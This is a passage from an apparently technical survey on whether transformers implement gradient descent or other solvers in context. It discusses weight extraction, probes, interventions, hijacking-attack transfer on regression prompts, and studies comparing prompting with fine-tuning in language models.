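Lutz and colleagues argue that gradient descent is a misleading description of this network, because gradient descent adjusts a classifier while the examples stay fixed, whereas this network moves the examples. The difference is small in the first layer. The query's label slot is still zero there, so the query attends by input similarity alone and receives an average of the centred labels. This update is the kernel gradient step that Dragutinović and colleagues found in one-layer softmax models.

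The mean-shift reading of the later layers depends on the learned values, because the same update rule could also perform kernel gradient descent. If the inputs stayed fixed and the label multiple were negative, each layer would subtract a smoothed version of the labels, which is a kernel gradient step on the squared error.

The best support for it is that unlabelled examples improve accuracy. They should help if points gather around their neighbours, because they show where the clusters are. Lutz and colleagues trained a network on prompts with eight labelled examples and up to 120 unlabelled ones, and its accuracy rose from about 75 percent to more than 80 percent as they added unlabelled examples. When they replaced the unlabelled examples with random noise, the network lost its advantage over a linear classifier trained on the labelled examples. A method that takes gradient steps on the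 labelled examples alone would gain nothing from the unlabelled ones.

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* reached a different conclusion about a similar task. However, its prompt already contains a weight vector and its network is trained to reproduce gradient descent, so there is little reason to expect that network to move the examples.

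### The preconditioner behind RAPID

*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) returned to regression with softmax attention. Each prompt has 15 Gaussian examples in 15 dimensions without noise, so the examples determine w exactly but S is usually badly conditioned. The network has one attention head per layer and up to 30 layers.

Random rotations replace the shuffles. At every layer, one rotation mixes the input coordinates and another mixes the examples. Mixing examples is valid because any linear combination of true equations y = w·x is also true for the same w. The layer runs attention on the mixed data and then rotates its output back.

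W_QK reduced to a number γ times the identity on the inputs, with zero for the labels, and W_VP reduced to a number α times the identity. Each layer therefore scores pairs of mixed examples by γ times the dot product of their inputs, applies a softmax, and adds α times the weighted average example to each example, including its label. It updates the query in the same way. As in EAGLE, the examples keep the same w, and the query's label slot accumulates minus the answer as the query's input shrinks. Schoolbook elimination also adds multiples of one equation to another, but it chooses the multiples to cancel particular entries.

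The two-example prompt shows how this improves conditioning. When γ is negative, each example attends most to the one with the lowest dot product. Rotating the prompt's examples by 45 degrees can give (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71), whose dot product is −4. Adding half of each to the other then gives (1.06, 1.06) and (−1.06, 1.06), which are perpendicular and equally long, so κ(S) falls from 9 to 1 in one step.

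Without the rotation, the same step would add half of (0, 1) to (3, 0) and half of (3, 0) to (0, 1), raising κ(S) to about 29. Rotating by 45 degrees the other way makes the dot product positive and raises κ(S) to 81. With 15 examples, each one nearly always has at least one negative dot product, so an unfavorable rotation matters less.

In the trained 30-layer networks, the median κ(S) fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, then rose again in some layers near the end. Training rewarded only the final prediction, so it did not directly reward any layer for improving the conditioning. In about 80 percent of layers, α and γ had opposite signs and α was between −1 and 1. In the median layer of this kind, κ(S) fell on 95.5 percent of test prompts.

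The simplified network has only two numbers per layer, but its predictions matched the original's with an R² above 0.98. The two networks' mean squared errors differed by 0.0064, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. These comparisons cover only the final predictions, but Lutz and colleagues also show that κ(S) changes similarly across the intermediate layers of both networks.

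### An algorithm outside the textbook list?

The network's error fell with depth along a different curve from that of gradient descent or conjugate gradient run for the same number of steps. At 30 layers, the errors of separately trained networks correlated at about 0.8 with each other but below 0.5 with those of either solver. The comparison with conjugate gradient is less informative because, in exact arithmetic, that method finishes a 15-dimensional problem in 15 steps. Much of its error after 30 steps is therefore probably rounding error, which no network should be expected to reproduce.

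Gradient descent and conjugate gradient are also the only two solvers in the comparison. It omits Newton–Schulz and GD++, which is closely related to the extracted rule. When the scores are small, each softmax weight is approximately a constant, the same for every example, plus a term proportional to the score. If α and γ have opposite signs, the proportional term subtracts from each example a combination of the others weighted by dot products, as EAGLE does. The constant term adds the average of the mixed examples to every example. Linear attention lacks this constant term, which would push the examples in the same direction at every layer if there were no rotations.

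When the scores are large, each example attends almost entirely to the one most opposed to it, and no solver discussed so far works that way. How new the algorithm is therefore depends on the size of γ relative to the dot products. The algorithm is also slower than GD++ with step sizes suited to each prompt, which would reduce κ(S) from 3,000 to below 10 in eight layers.

Lutz and colleagues based their standalone algorithm, RAPID (Randomized Anytime Preconditioning by Iterative Dynamics), on the large-score case. It prepares a linear system for conjugate gradient. At each step it mixes the coordinates at random, finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row, and adds a small multiple of the corresponding row and column. On 1,024-dimensional matrices with a condition number of 10⁴, 500 steps brought the average condition number below 7 for all four eigenvalue distributions tested. Conjugate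 gradient then needed 10 to 18 iterations on average, compared with 128 to 373 without RAPID. RAPID also improved the conditioning of all 31 matrices taken from a public collection of real problems.

They also proved that an idealised version reaches any fixed condition number in O(d log d log κ) expected steps, where κ is the condition number of the starting matrix. This shows that the idea works as an algorithm, but it isn't further evidence about the transformer, because RAPID replaces the softmax with a hard choice and takes hundreds of small steps where the network takes 30 large ones.

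Earlier results also suggested that the textbook list is too short. Vladymyrov and colleagues described what linear attention learned on data with varying noise as an intricate optimization algorithm of its own, and Hagiwara found a network that used a closed-form solution instead of iterating. A better fit to Newton–Schulz than to gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that a network runs Newton–Schulz, because the network may be running an algorithm that isn't on the list.

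### How much of the simplicity did training choose?

A simple rule is more impressive if the network could have learned a complicated one. We can measure that freedom by counting how many different numbers each setup allowed per layer. Weights that work equally well under every shuffle can have only six different numbers per matrix in the classification network. Weights that work equally well under every rotation of the inputs can have only two per matrix.

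| Network | Entries in W_QK and W_VP together | Numbers that exact symmetry allows | Numbers in the extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 800 | 800, as nothing imposed symmetry | 2 |
| Classification with shuffles | 200 | 12 | 4 |
| Regression with rotations | 512 | 4 | 2 |

In the networks with shuffles or rotations, the experimenters had removed most of the complexity before training. Training then set some of the remaining numbers to zero or tied them together, and determined the values of the rest. EAGLE is stronger evidence that training itself can produce a simple structure. Its training matrices are statistically the same after any rotation of the examples, which favours weights that are multiples of the identity, but nothing forced the weights to take that form.

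A further problem is that the rotations that mix examples remain part of the computation, because softmax attention does not commute with them. Shuffling or rotating the input coordinates, by contrast, does not change the output once the weights are symmetric, so one can leave that step out. The two-example prompt shows how much can depend on the rotations that mix examples. Lutz and colleagues did not compare the rotated network with a transformer trained without rotations, as they did for classification. Until someone makes that comparison, their rule describes softmax attention combined with random mixing, which ordinary transformers do not have.

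Hagiwara's result also depends on how the network was trained. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* reports that the closed-form solution appears mainly in networks trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and does not fully explain even them.

All these networks are also small. The three that Lutz and colleagues analysed have no MLPs or layer normalization, and each needs only one head, except where they split the examples among several heads. Nobody has reduced the weights of a larger transformer, such as the one Fu and colleagues used, to a few numbers.

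### Would another rule fit as well?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that the usual standards of interpretability research do not single out one explanation of a network. Several algorithms could pass the same causal tests on one network, and one algorithm could match several different parts of it.

Reading the update from the weights leaves less room for this than searching the activations for a match, because the rule follows by algebra from the simplified matrices. Some freedom remains in how the rule is described and how the matrices are simplified. EAGLE can be written as a rule that transforms data or as one that updates w, and no experiment on the network could decide between them, since they are the same computation. The simplification discards terms that hardly affect predictions on the training distribution, so two rules that differ only in those terms would fit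 equally well there but could diverge elsewhere.

Larger labels would expose some of these terms in the network behind RAPID. The extracted rule's attention scores don't depend on the labels, so multiplying all the labels by ten should multiply each of the rule's predictions by exactly ten. If the simplification removed small label entries from the original W_QK, their contribution to the original network's scores would grow by a factor of up to a hundred. Comparing the original network with the extracted rule on such prompts would show whether the discarded entries matter.

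## Can probes, attack transfer and interventions tell the candidates apart?

When a transformer is too large for anyone to read its algorithm from the weights, researchers have searched its activations for traces of a solver, or altered the prompt or the activations and measured how the output changed.

### Decoding Xᵀy and the weight vector

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network's weights stay frozen. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for Xᵀy and the least-squares w in a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression. Each probe took a fixed weighted average of one layer's activations over all positions, then passed it through a linear map or an MLP with 512 hidden units. Xᵀy became decodable around layer 7 and w around layer 12. The MLP did better than the linear map, so the network does not seem to store either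 quantity as a plain vector. Probes did much worse on a control network trained with the same w in every prompt.

This order fits the formula w = S⁻¹Xᵀy, but it also fits every candidate solver, since they all start from Xᵀy and end near the same w. Also, with 40 Gaussian examples in four dimensions, Xᵀy is close to 40w, and a rescaled copy of either vector explains about 89 percent of the variance of the other. A probe for one can therefore score well even if the layer encodes only the other.

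A failed probe would be just as ambiguous. The linear attention construction for gradient descent stores only inputs and residuals, never w or Xᵀy. The probe averages the tokens before its nonlinear part, so it could recover little of either vector from that network. But the same probe would succeed on Akyürek and colleagues' gradient descent construction, which writes w into the activations. The probes are therefore better evidence of where a network stores its estimate than of how it computes that estimate.

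Akyürek and colleagues also found that the textbook predictor closest to the network changed with depth. One-layer models best matched a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and models with eight or more best matched least squares. Extra width had a similar effect, while noisier labels moved the best match back towards ridge regression.

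As a single solver runs for longer, it passes through the same stages that have been described as algorithmic phase transitions with depth. On the two-example prompt, gradient descent with step size 0.1 reaches (0.9, 0.1) after one step, (1.00, 0.57) after eight and (1.00, 1.00) after 64. The second estimate is close to the ridge answer for λ = 0.8, (0.92, 0.56), and the third is the least-squares answer. Newton–Schulz started from 0.1 times the identity gives the same three estimates after 0, 3 and 6 steps.

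### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) counts this as a main limitation of probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information that is left over from earlier processing and that later layers never use.

One remedy is to remove the information and see whether performance suffers, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does for language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also lists two checks. Removing the same amount of random information should hurt performance less, and putting the target information back should restore it. For regression, removing Xᵀy would show whether later layers still need it, but not which solver they run. The usual removal methods also erase only what a linear map can decode, so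 they could leave Xᵀy in place if the network encodes it nonlinearly.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, also tried to change the network's estimate. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and widths from 2 to 32, on regression with a single input, y = wx. Larger models usually encoded w linearly, some encoded its square, and many of the smallest did not encode it at all. They then fitted a map from w and w² to the activations and used it to write w = 0.5 into them.

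In four of the 25 models, the intervention changed the outputs as if w were 0.5. In five it changed them partly, and in 16 it failed. Where the model had encoded w², the outputs implied values of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the model read w from that encoding.

The four successes are good evidence that those networks use w. The failures are harder to interpret, because the fitted map may have produced an activation that poorly matches a normal one. A network can also predict without w by computing x₂/x₁ and multiplying it by y₁, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out. Even a success doesn't show which solver the network uses, because with one input S is a single number and its condition number is always 1.

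### Vectors that only some solvers compute

A more informative target is a vector that only some candidates compute. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) looked for the current input x multiplied by (S + I/λ)⁻¹, where λ sets the strength of a ridge penalty. Gradient descent that updates only the labels never forms this vector, but methods that precondition the inputs form it or something close to it.

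Their networks predicted the next state of a dynamical system, which amounts to regressing each state on the one before. Linear probes for the preconditioned input improved with depth and sequence length in six-layer linear attention networks and in seven-layer full softmax transformers.

The improvement with length is weak evidence. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, S approaches a multiple of the identity on long prompts, so the unprocessed input already predicts S⁻¹x well. For Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the unprocessed input explains about 46 percent of the variance of S⁻¹x with 40 examples and 89 percent with 200. The improvement with depth is stronger evidence, because the unprocessed input is available from the first layer. It counts against plain gradient descent but doesn't single out one preconditioned method. GD++ moves the inputs towards a multiple of S^(−1/2)x,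 while Fu and colleagues' construction of Newton–Schulz computes S⁻¹x. Separate probes for these two vectors, on prompts where S is badly conditioned, could help distinguish the methods.

Finding an intermediate quantity from one solver in a network doesn't rule out the other solvers. Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers to predict the motion of a simple oscillator and compared three numerical methods the networks might use. They could decode the characteristic quantities of all three. These quantities are a matrix, its powers and its exponential, so a network that encodes one of them already holds the information for the others. The researchers concluded that the networks use the matrix exponential, partly because it was the best encoded.

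*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* also reports an intervention that replaced one softmax attention layer of a trained transformer with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. When the inputs had enough dimensions, the network worked almost as well, unless the replaced layer was the first, which mainly copies neighbouring tokens together. So the theory of linear attention may describe the later attention layers of some softmax transformers fairly well. But only one layer was replaced at a time, and the MLPs and layer normalization stayed in place.

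### Attacks on the prompt

Two networks that agree on ordinary prompts may disagree on unusual ones. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues tested this with hijacking attacks, which alter a few examples so that the model gives a particular wrong answer. They reasoned that if two models run the same algorithm, an attack built against one should push the other to the same wrong answer.

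They trained GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 16 layers on Garg and colleagues' task with 40 examples per prompt. To build an attack, they ran 100 steps of gradient descent on the chosen examples. In the transfer experiments, they altered either the inputs of three examples or the labels of seven, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts.

A single linear attention layer takes one gradient step, and there is a proof that altering one example is enough to make it produce any answer. Attacks using the formula from that proof made the GPT-2-style models less accurate, but at every depth the answers stayed far from the attacker's target.

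The two-example prompt shows how little this implies. For the query (1, 2), the correct answer is 3. Suppose an attacker wants one gradient step of size 0.2 to predict 10, and changes the second label from 1 to 20.5:

| Method | Original prompt | Attacked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 2.2 | 10 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.08 | 15.1 |
| Least squares | 3 | 42 |

The attack misses its target as soon as gradient descent takes a second step. The failed transfer therefore rules out a single gradient step but not gradient descent in general. The accuracy of deep transformers had already ruled out a single step.

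The comparison with least squares is more informative, because every candidate solver reaches the least-squares solution if it converges. Attacks transferred poorly here too. Among attacks that altered inputs, those built against least squares transferred to transformers better than those built against transformers transferred to least squares. Anwar and colleagues infer that transformers have additional weaknesses. The transformers therefore do not run any solver to convergence on such prompts. But altering an input also changes the eigenvalues of S, so a network that runs gradient descent or GD++ with stored step sizes could fail in the same way.

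Altered labels give a cleaner test because they leave S unchanged. For any new labels y′, Xᵀy′ equals Sw′, where w′ is the least-squares fit to y′. Gradient descent, GD++ and Newton–Schulz use the labels only through Xᵀy, so their output is the same as if w′ had generated the labels. If a network runs one of them and is accurate to 1 percent on ordinary prompts, it should be about equally accurate with altered labels, relative to the size of w′. A much larger relative error would be evidence against all three.

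Anwar and colleagues found that the predictions of transformers and least squares differed more as the attacker's target moved away from the correct answer. However, they measured the squared difference without dividing by the size of the predictions, so some of the increase may only reflect larger labels.

### Different algorithms or different errors?

More surprisingly, attacks did not always transfer well between transformers that differed only in random seed. They transferred well between models with three or six layers but progressively worse between deeper ones, although the models were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from different seeds, but acknowledge that the models could instead have learned different parameterizations of the same algorithm.

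The second explanation needs only ordinary gradient descent. In the earlier example, every prompt's inputs have the same scale in all directions, and training covers only the scales 1 and 100. One four-layer network stores the step sizes 1, 1, 1/100 and 1/100, and another stores 1, 1/100, 1/100 and 1/100. Both have zero error at the training scales. At the untrained scale of 50.5, the first multiplies the error by 600 and the second by −6. An attacker searching for such weak points will find different ones in each network. Deeper networks have more coefficients that training can leave undetermined, which would explain why transfer gets worse with depth.

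Training on attacked prompts also shows that a network's behavior on ordinary prompts only loosely determines its behavior on attacked ones. Anwar and colleagues trained models for a further 100,000 steps on prompts with altered inputs. The models became much harder to hijack and lost little accuracy on ordinary prompts.

Evidence from weights is mixed on whether different seeds lead to the same mechanism. The ten training runs behind EAGLE all produced the same pattern, but Hagiwara found one training run that might not use layer normalization for the division in the closed-form solution. Seeds can therefore lead to different mechanisms in at least some small networks. Nobody has compared the weights of the deep transformers that attacks fail to transfer between.

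### Changing inputs and labels between layers

A better test would be one where the candidates predict different outcomes. GD++ transforms the inputs x_i and gradient descent does not, so an experimenter could restore the original inputs after every layer. This would remove the preconditioner from a network that relies on GD++, but would not affect a network that updates only its labels.

The reverse test hides the labels at first and inserts them partway through. A gradient descent network would lose all its progress, which consists of changes to the labels, but a GD++ network would keep its transformed inputs.

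Two networks can each solve the two-example prompt in two layers. One takes gradient steps of size 1/9 and 1. The other uses the GD++ settings from earlier, transforming the inputs in the first layer and taking a gradient step in the second.

| Intervention | Gradient descent predicts | GD++ predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Restore the original inputs after layer 1 | 3 | 12.9 |
| Insert the labels only after layer 1 | 11 | 3 |

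The contrast would be weaker in a trained GD++ network, because every layer usually changes both inputs and labels. Part of the damage also comes from step sizes that no longer suit the inputs, so the experimenter should retune the step sizes before measuring the preconditioner's contribution.

Nobody seems to have published either test on a trained network. Ahn and colleagues trained networks that could not transform their inputs, and Vladymyrov and colleagues compared GD++ with less restricted networks. Those experiments show what each architecture can learn, not what an unrestricted network relies on.

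The tests are easiest in linear attention networks with one token per example, where inputs and labels are stored in known positions. In an ordinary transformer, the experimenter would first have to find the directions that hold the transformed inputs. Fu and colleagues' construction keeps the original x_i and stores Mx_i in a separate slot, so restoring x_i would change nothing. Hiding the labels from all but the last five layers would also change nothing, because the earlier layers don't use them.

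Swapping activations between prompts raises similar difficulties. Zhao warns that a copied value may be incompatible with its new context, that correlated variables may move together, and that a second circuit may do the same job. The first problem is unavoidable when a network stores its estimate as residuals, because prompt A's residuals are specific to A's inputs and are meaningless when combined with B's.

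The experimenter can instead calculate what B's residuals would be for a chosen estimate and write those in. On the two-example prompt, the estimate (1, 0) leaves residuals of 0 and 1 and predicts 1 for the query (1, 2). If the next layer takes a gradient step of size 0.2, the prediction should become 1.4. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the closest published test, an experiment with one input, but they checked only whether the output followed the new w, not whether later layers improved on it as a particular solver would.

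### Splitting the labels

Before it converges, conjugate gradient breaks the sum rule described earlier. To look for this in a network, we can keep the inputs fixed and compare the weight vectors that an intermediate layer implies for labels y, labels y′ and their sum.

The experimenter should divide the sum by √2. If w and w′ are independent Gaussian vectors, (w + w′)/√2 has the same distribution as either, so all three prompts look like ordinary training prompts. This matters because transformers can fail badly on labels of an unfamiliar size, as Liu and colleagues found. The readouts that Fu and colleagues fitted to each layer would suit the test because they are linear apart from a constant, which the experimenter can subtract.

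This test also seems to be unpublished. In a related test, Akyürek and colleagues checked whether the network's final predictions were linear in the query. In eight dimensions, the predictions were noticeably nonlinear with few examples and became more linear as the number of examples approached eight. Least squares predictions are linear in the query for any number of examples, so the trained network differs from least squares on short prompts, even though the two make similar predictions.

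### Testing the tests

We should check that such tests give the right answer on networks whose algorithm is known before using them to identify an unknown one. Hand-built weights exist for gradient descent and Newton–Schulz. For conjugate gradient, *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trainable layer that runs the solver explicitly. The layer solves a ridge regression for every query, with the keys as inputs and the values as labels. The number of solver steps is adjustable, and with zero steps the layer reduces to a form of linear attention.

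The MesaNet layer runs conjugate gradient, but it would pass the label test as if it ran a linear method. Conjugate gradient can compute the prediction bᵀS⁻¹x_query in two ways. It can solve Sw = b and multiply w by the query, or it can solve a system like Sz = x_query and multiply z by b, as MesaNet does. MesaNet uses the labels only in that final multiplication, so its prediction is linear in the labels after any number of steps, but before convergence it is not linear in the query.

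The table shows one conjugate gradient step of each kind on the two-example prompt with query (1, 2), without the ridge penalty. To split the labels, we run the step once with labels (3, 0) and once with (0, 1), then add the predictions. To split the query, we do the same with queries (1, 0) and (0, 2).

| System solved | Single run | Labels split | Query split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sw = b | 1.24 | 3 | 1.24 |
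| Sz = x_query | 4.23 | 4.23 | 3 |

Anyone searching for conjugate gradient therefore has to split the query as well as the labels. The nonlinearity that Akyürek and colleagues found doesn't match the second version well. Conjugate gradient finishes sooner when there are fewer examples, so its predictions should be closest to linear on the shortest prompts, where the network's were least linear. Softmax attention and MLPs are a more likely cause of the nonlinearity.

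MesaNet runs all its steps inside one layer, so readouts between layers would miss the intermediate estimates, but an experimenter could recover them by limiting the number of steps. Related layers could serve as controls for other solvers. DeltaNet takes one gradient step per example as it reads the prompt, and the earlier mesa-layer in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* updates an inverse matrix with the Sherman–Morrison formula. The surrounding layers can still learn to do part of the computation, so the solver inside such a layer may not be the whole algorithm.

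Attack transfer needs a control in which both networks have learned the same algorithm. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to output the least-squares gradient, and applying one repeatedly amounts to gradient descent. Two of these networks trained from different seeds would have learned the same algorithm by design, at least on ordinary prompts. If attacks failed to transfer between them, the poor transfer between deep transformers would no longer be evidence that those transformers run different algorithms.

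## Do language models trained on text run any of these optimizers?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from networks trained on the same kind of task they were tested on. The claim that language models trained on text also run gradient descent dates from December 2022, the same month as von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

### The claim that a prompt fine-tunes the model

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that examples in a prompt change a GPT model's behaviour much as fine-tuning on them would. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights.

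Dai and colleagues start from a linear layer W₀. Gradient descent on inputs x_i with error signals e_i adds ΔW = Σ e_i x_iᵀ to the layer. For a new input x, this change adds Σ e_i (x_i·x) to the output, which is linear attention with the errors as values, the old inputs as keys and x as the query. They then use the same equivalence to interpret attention as a weight update. If we drop the softmax, attention to the prompt's examples adds Σ v_i (k_i·q) to the output, which is what a weight change ΔW = Σ v_i k_iᵀ would add. They call the values v_i "meta-gradients".

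Whatever the model's weights, even random ones, every ΔW of this form is a gradient step on some loss, such as −Σ v_i·(Wk_i), but that loss need not measure any error. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are the residuals of a regression, so the loss is the squared error. Dai and colleagues did not show that GPT's values are the errors of anything.

They therefore relied on experiments with two GPT models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and gave them up to 32 examples from six classification datasets. For comparison, they fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same examples, in the same order, with one pass through the data. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of test items corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also got right.

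| Dataset | No examples | Fine-tuned | Examples in the prompt | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five levels) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| MR (film reviews) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| CB (inference) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

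Dai and colleagues took the high shares as a sign that the two processes behave alike. But a model that is right on 90 percent of all items will be right on about 90 percent of almost any subset. On SST2 and Subj, the share is no higher than the prompted model's overall accuracy. The shares on SST5 and CB are better evidence, though CB has only 56 test items. The table also shows a large difference between the two processes on SST2, where the prompt raised accuracy by 22 points and fine-tuning raised it by three.

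Prompting and fine-tuning changed the models' attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The cosine between the two changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. The rankings of example tokens by attention were also somewhat similar under prompting and fine-tuning, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21, respectively.

Dai and colleagues also built a "momentum" attention layer, which adds a running average of earlier values to the usual output. In a 350-million-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on six datasets from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. This gain is weak support for the theory, because the layer averages over positions in the text, while heavy-ball averages over successive estimates. As they acknowledge, the layer also strengthens the model's preference for recent tokens, which had already helped language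 models.

### Order sensitivity

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that earlier theory had shown only that some weights could run gradient descent, not that training on text produces such weights. Their main argument is that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples in its prompt, so any algorithm equivalent to in-context learning would have to depend on order in the same way. Gradient descent on a whole batch doesn't, because it sums over the examples.

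They tested this on LLaMa-7B by giving it eight AGNews examples in ten different orders. Changing the order affected its output probabilities much more than those of models fine-tuned with gradient descent. It also affected them more than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can process examples one at a time and so can be sensitive to order.

This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but not a network whose layers take gradient steps. Language models use causal attention, so each example can draw only on itself and on earlier ones. Take the examples (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 1) with label 2, which w = (1, 1) fits, and apply two of von Oswald and colleagues' layers with step size 0.5:

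| Estimate that the query receives | Full attention | Causal, (1, 0) first | Causal, (1, 1) first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.75) | (1.5, 0.75) | (1.25, 1) |

The query attends to every example, so the first step is the same in all three columns. But under causal attention the earlier example's residual leaves out the later example, and this error carries into the second step. A causal model with weights built for gradient descent therefore gives answers that depend on the order of the examples.

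The comparison with stochastic gradient descent depends on the learning rate, because the rate affects how sensitive the optimizer is to the order of examples. When the rate is small, halving it cuts the effect of swapping two examples to about a quarter.

Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning on four datasets, using one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole of LLaMa-7B or the value matrix of a single layer, for 200 passes. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how closely the probabilities of the shared tokens agreed. Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three measures, by amounts that varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. The outputs from two prompts with the same examples in different orders were more similar to each other than to the outputs from fine-tuning.

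However, most pairs of fine-tuned models, saved at different points or trained at different learning rates, also had little overlap with each other. Low overlap therefore cannot show that prompting is not gradient descent. Accuracy is more informative, because fine-tuning needed far more examples than prompting to do about as well. On AGNews, fine-tuning reached only 42 percent with eight examples and 69 percent with 512, and prompting achieved about 69 percent with far fewer than 512.

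Their objection based on the weights is weaker. At LLaMa's size, the key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99 percent zeros, and LLaMa's are far denser. But rotating the coordinates of the residual stream fills in the zeros without changing the computation.

### Untrained models score as well

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Dai and colleagues' measurements and, as a control, ran the same comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity between changes in attention output was 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model.

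They also found that the original measure can make unrelated changes look similar, because Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose the output without examples is z, and that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each with three times the squared length of z. After scaling and subtraction, the two changes point along r − z and r′ − z, and the shared −z gives them a cosine of 0.25. That is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

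For attention patterns, Deutch and colleagues measured the similarity between changes in the scores instead of between the raw scores. On this measure, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, though the trained model did not do better on every dataset. The comparison with an untrained model therefore leaves a little evidence from attention patterns and none from attention outputs.

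They also identified a structural mismatch, which they call layer causality. In a forward pass, a layer's output depends only on earlier layers, but fine-tuning updates a layer's weights using gradients from later layers, which a single forward pass cannot supply. They proposed a variant that respects this limit by turning each layer's attention output directly into a next-token prediction, calculating the error, and updating that layer alone.

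This layer-causal gradient descent raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and the similarity of changes in attention patterns from 0.27 to 0.34, but both remain low. The variant also makes larger updates than ordinary fine-tuning, which could account for some of the increase. Deutch and colleagues did not tune its learning rate.

They replied to Shen and colleagues' point about order that gradient descent also depends on order when it processes examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues had done. They also pointed out that Dai and colleagues used "gradient descent" to mean updates to the language model itself, while von Oswald and colleagues used it to mean updates to a small regression model represented in the activations. Evidence against the first kind of update does not settle whether a language model performs the second.

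### Later weight-update accounts

Later work kept the idea that a prompt acts like a change of weights. *Learning without training* (2025) describes how a transformer block absorbs its context into an implicit update, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to later blocks. The algebra is short. Suppose attention delivers a to the MLP without the context and a′ with it. If W is the MLP's first weight matrix, then

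Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖².

This equation holds exactly for any network and any prompt, so we cannot use it to distinguish a model that learns from one that does not. ΔW also depends on a, which changes with the query, so in general no single updated model answers all queries.

*Optimization-Inspired Few-Shot Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model's layers as preconditioned gradient steps and tunes the preconditioners on a few examples. It uses this view to design a training method but doesn't test whether it is true.

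### What makes text models harder to test

A prompt of film reviews has no known loss and no hidden w, unlike the regression prompts. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, asks which inner model GPT would be training, on which loss, and how it would work out that loss from the prompt. Von Oswald, commenting on another post there, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, limited his paper's claim to attention-only transformers on simple problems and wrote that he was looking for a way to check it in pretrained models.

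Language models also use knowledge from pretraining when they respond to a prompt. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that performance on an in-context task depends mathematically on the mix of tasks in pretraining. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how this knowledge affects numerical prediction in five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

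In one task, the model predicts how far a beam bends from its width and depth. Depth matters far more, but width and depth are equal in every example, so the model can't learn this from the numbers. The query then asks about a beam whose width and depth differ. Across 25 tasks of this kind, predictions followed the roles that the variable names implied, and swapping the names typically reversed the predictions. With neutral names, the models showed no preference between the two inputs.

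A solver that starts from zero and receives only X and y would give the same answer whatever the names. For this linear task, it would find the shortest w that fits the examples, which weights both inputs equally. The models' behaviour could still fit a solver that starts from a remembered guess and corrects it. When Ma and colleagues added examples that contradicted the names, predictions moved towards the examples, and in four of the five models the shift was consistent with Bayesian updating. This doesn't identify the algorithm the models use, because Bayesian updating only describes an estimator.

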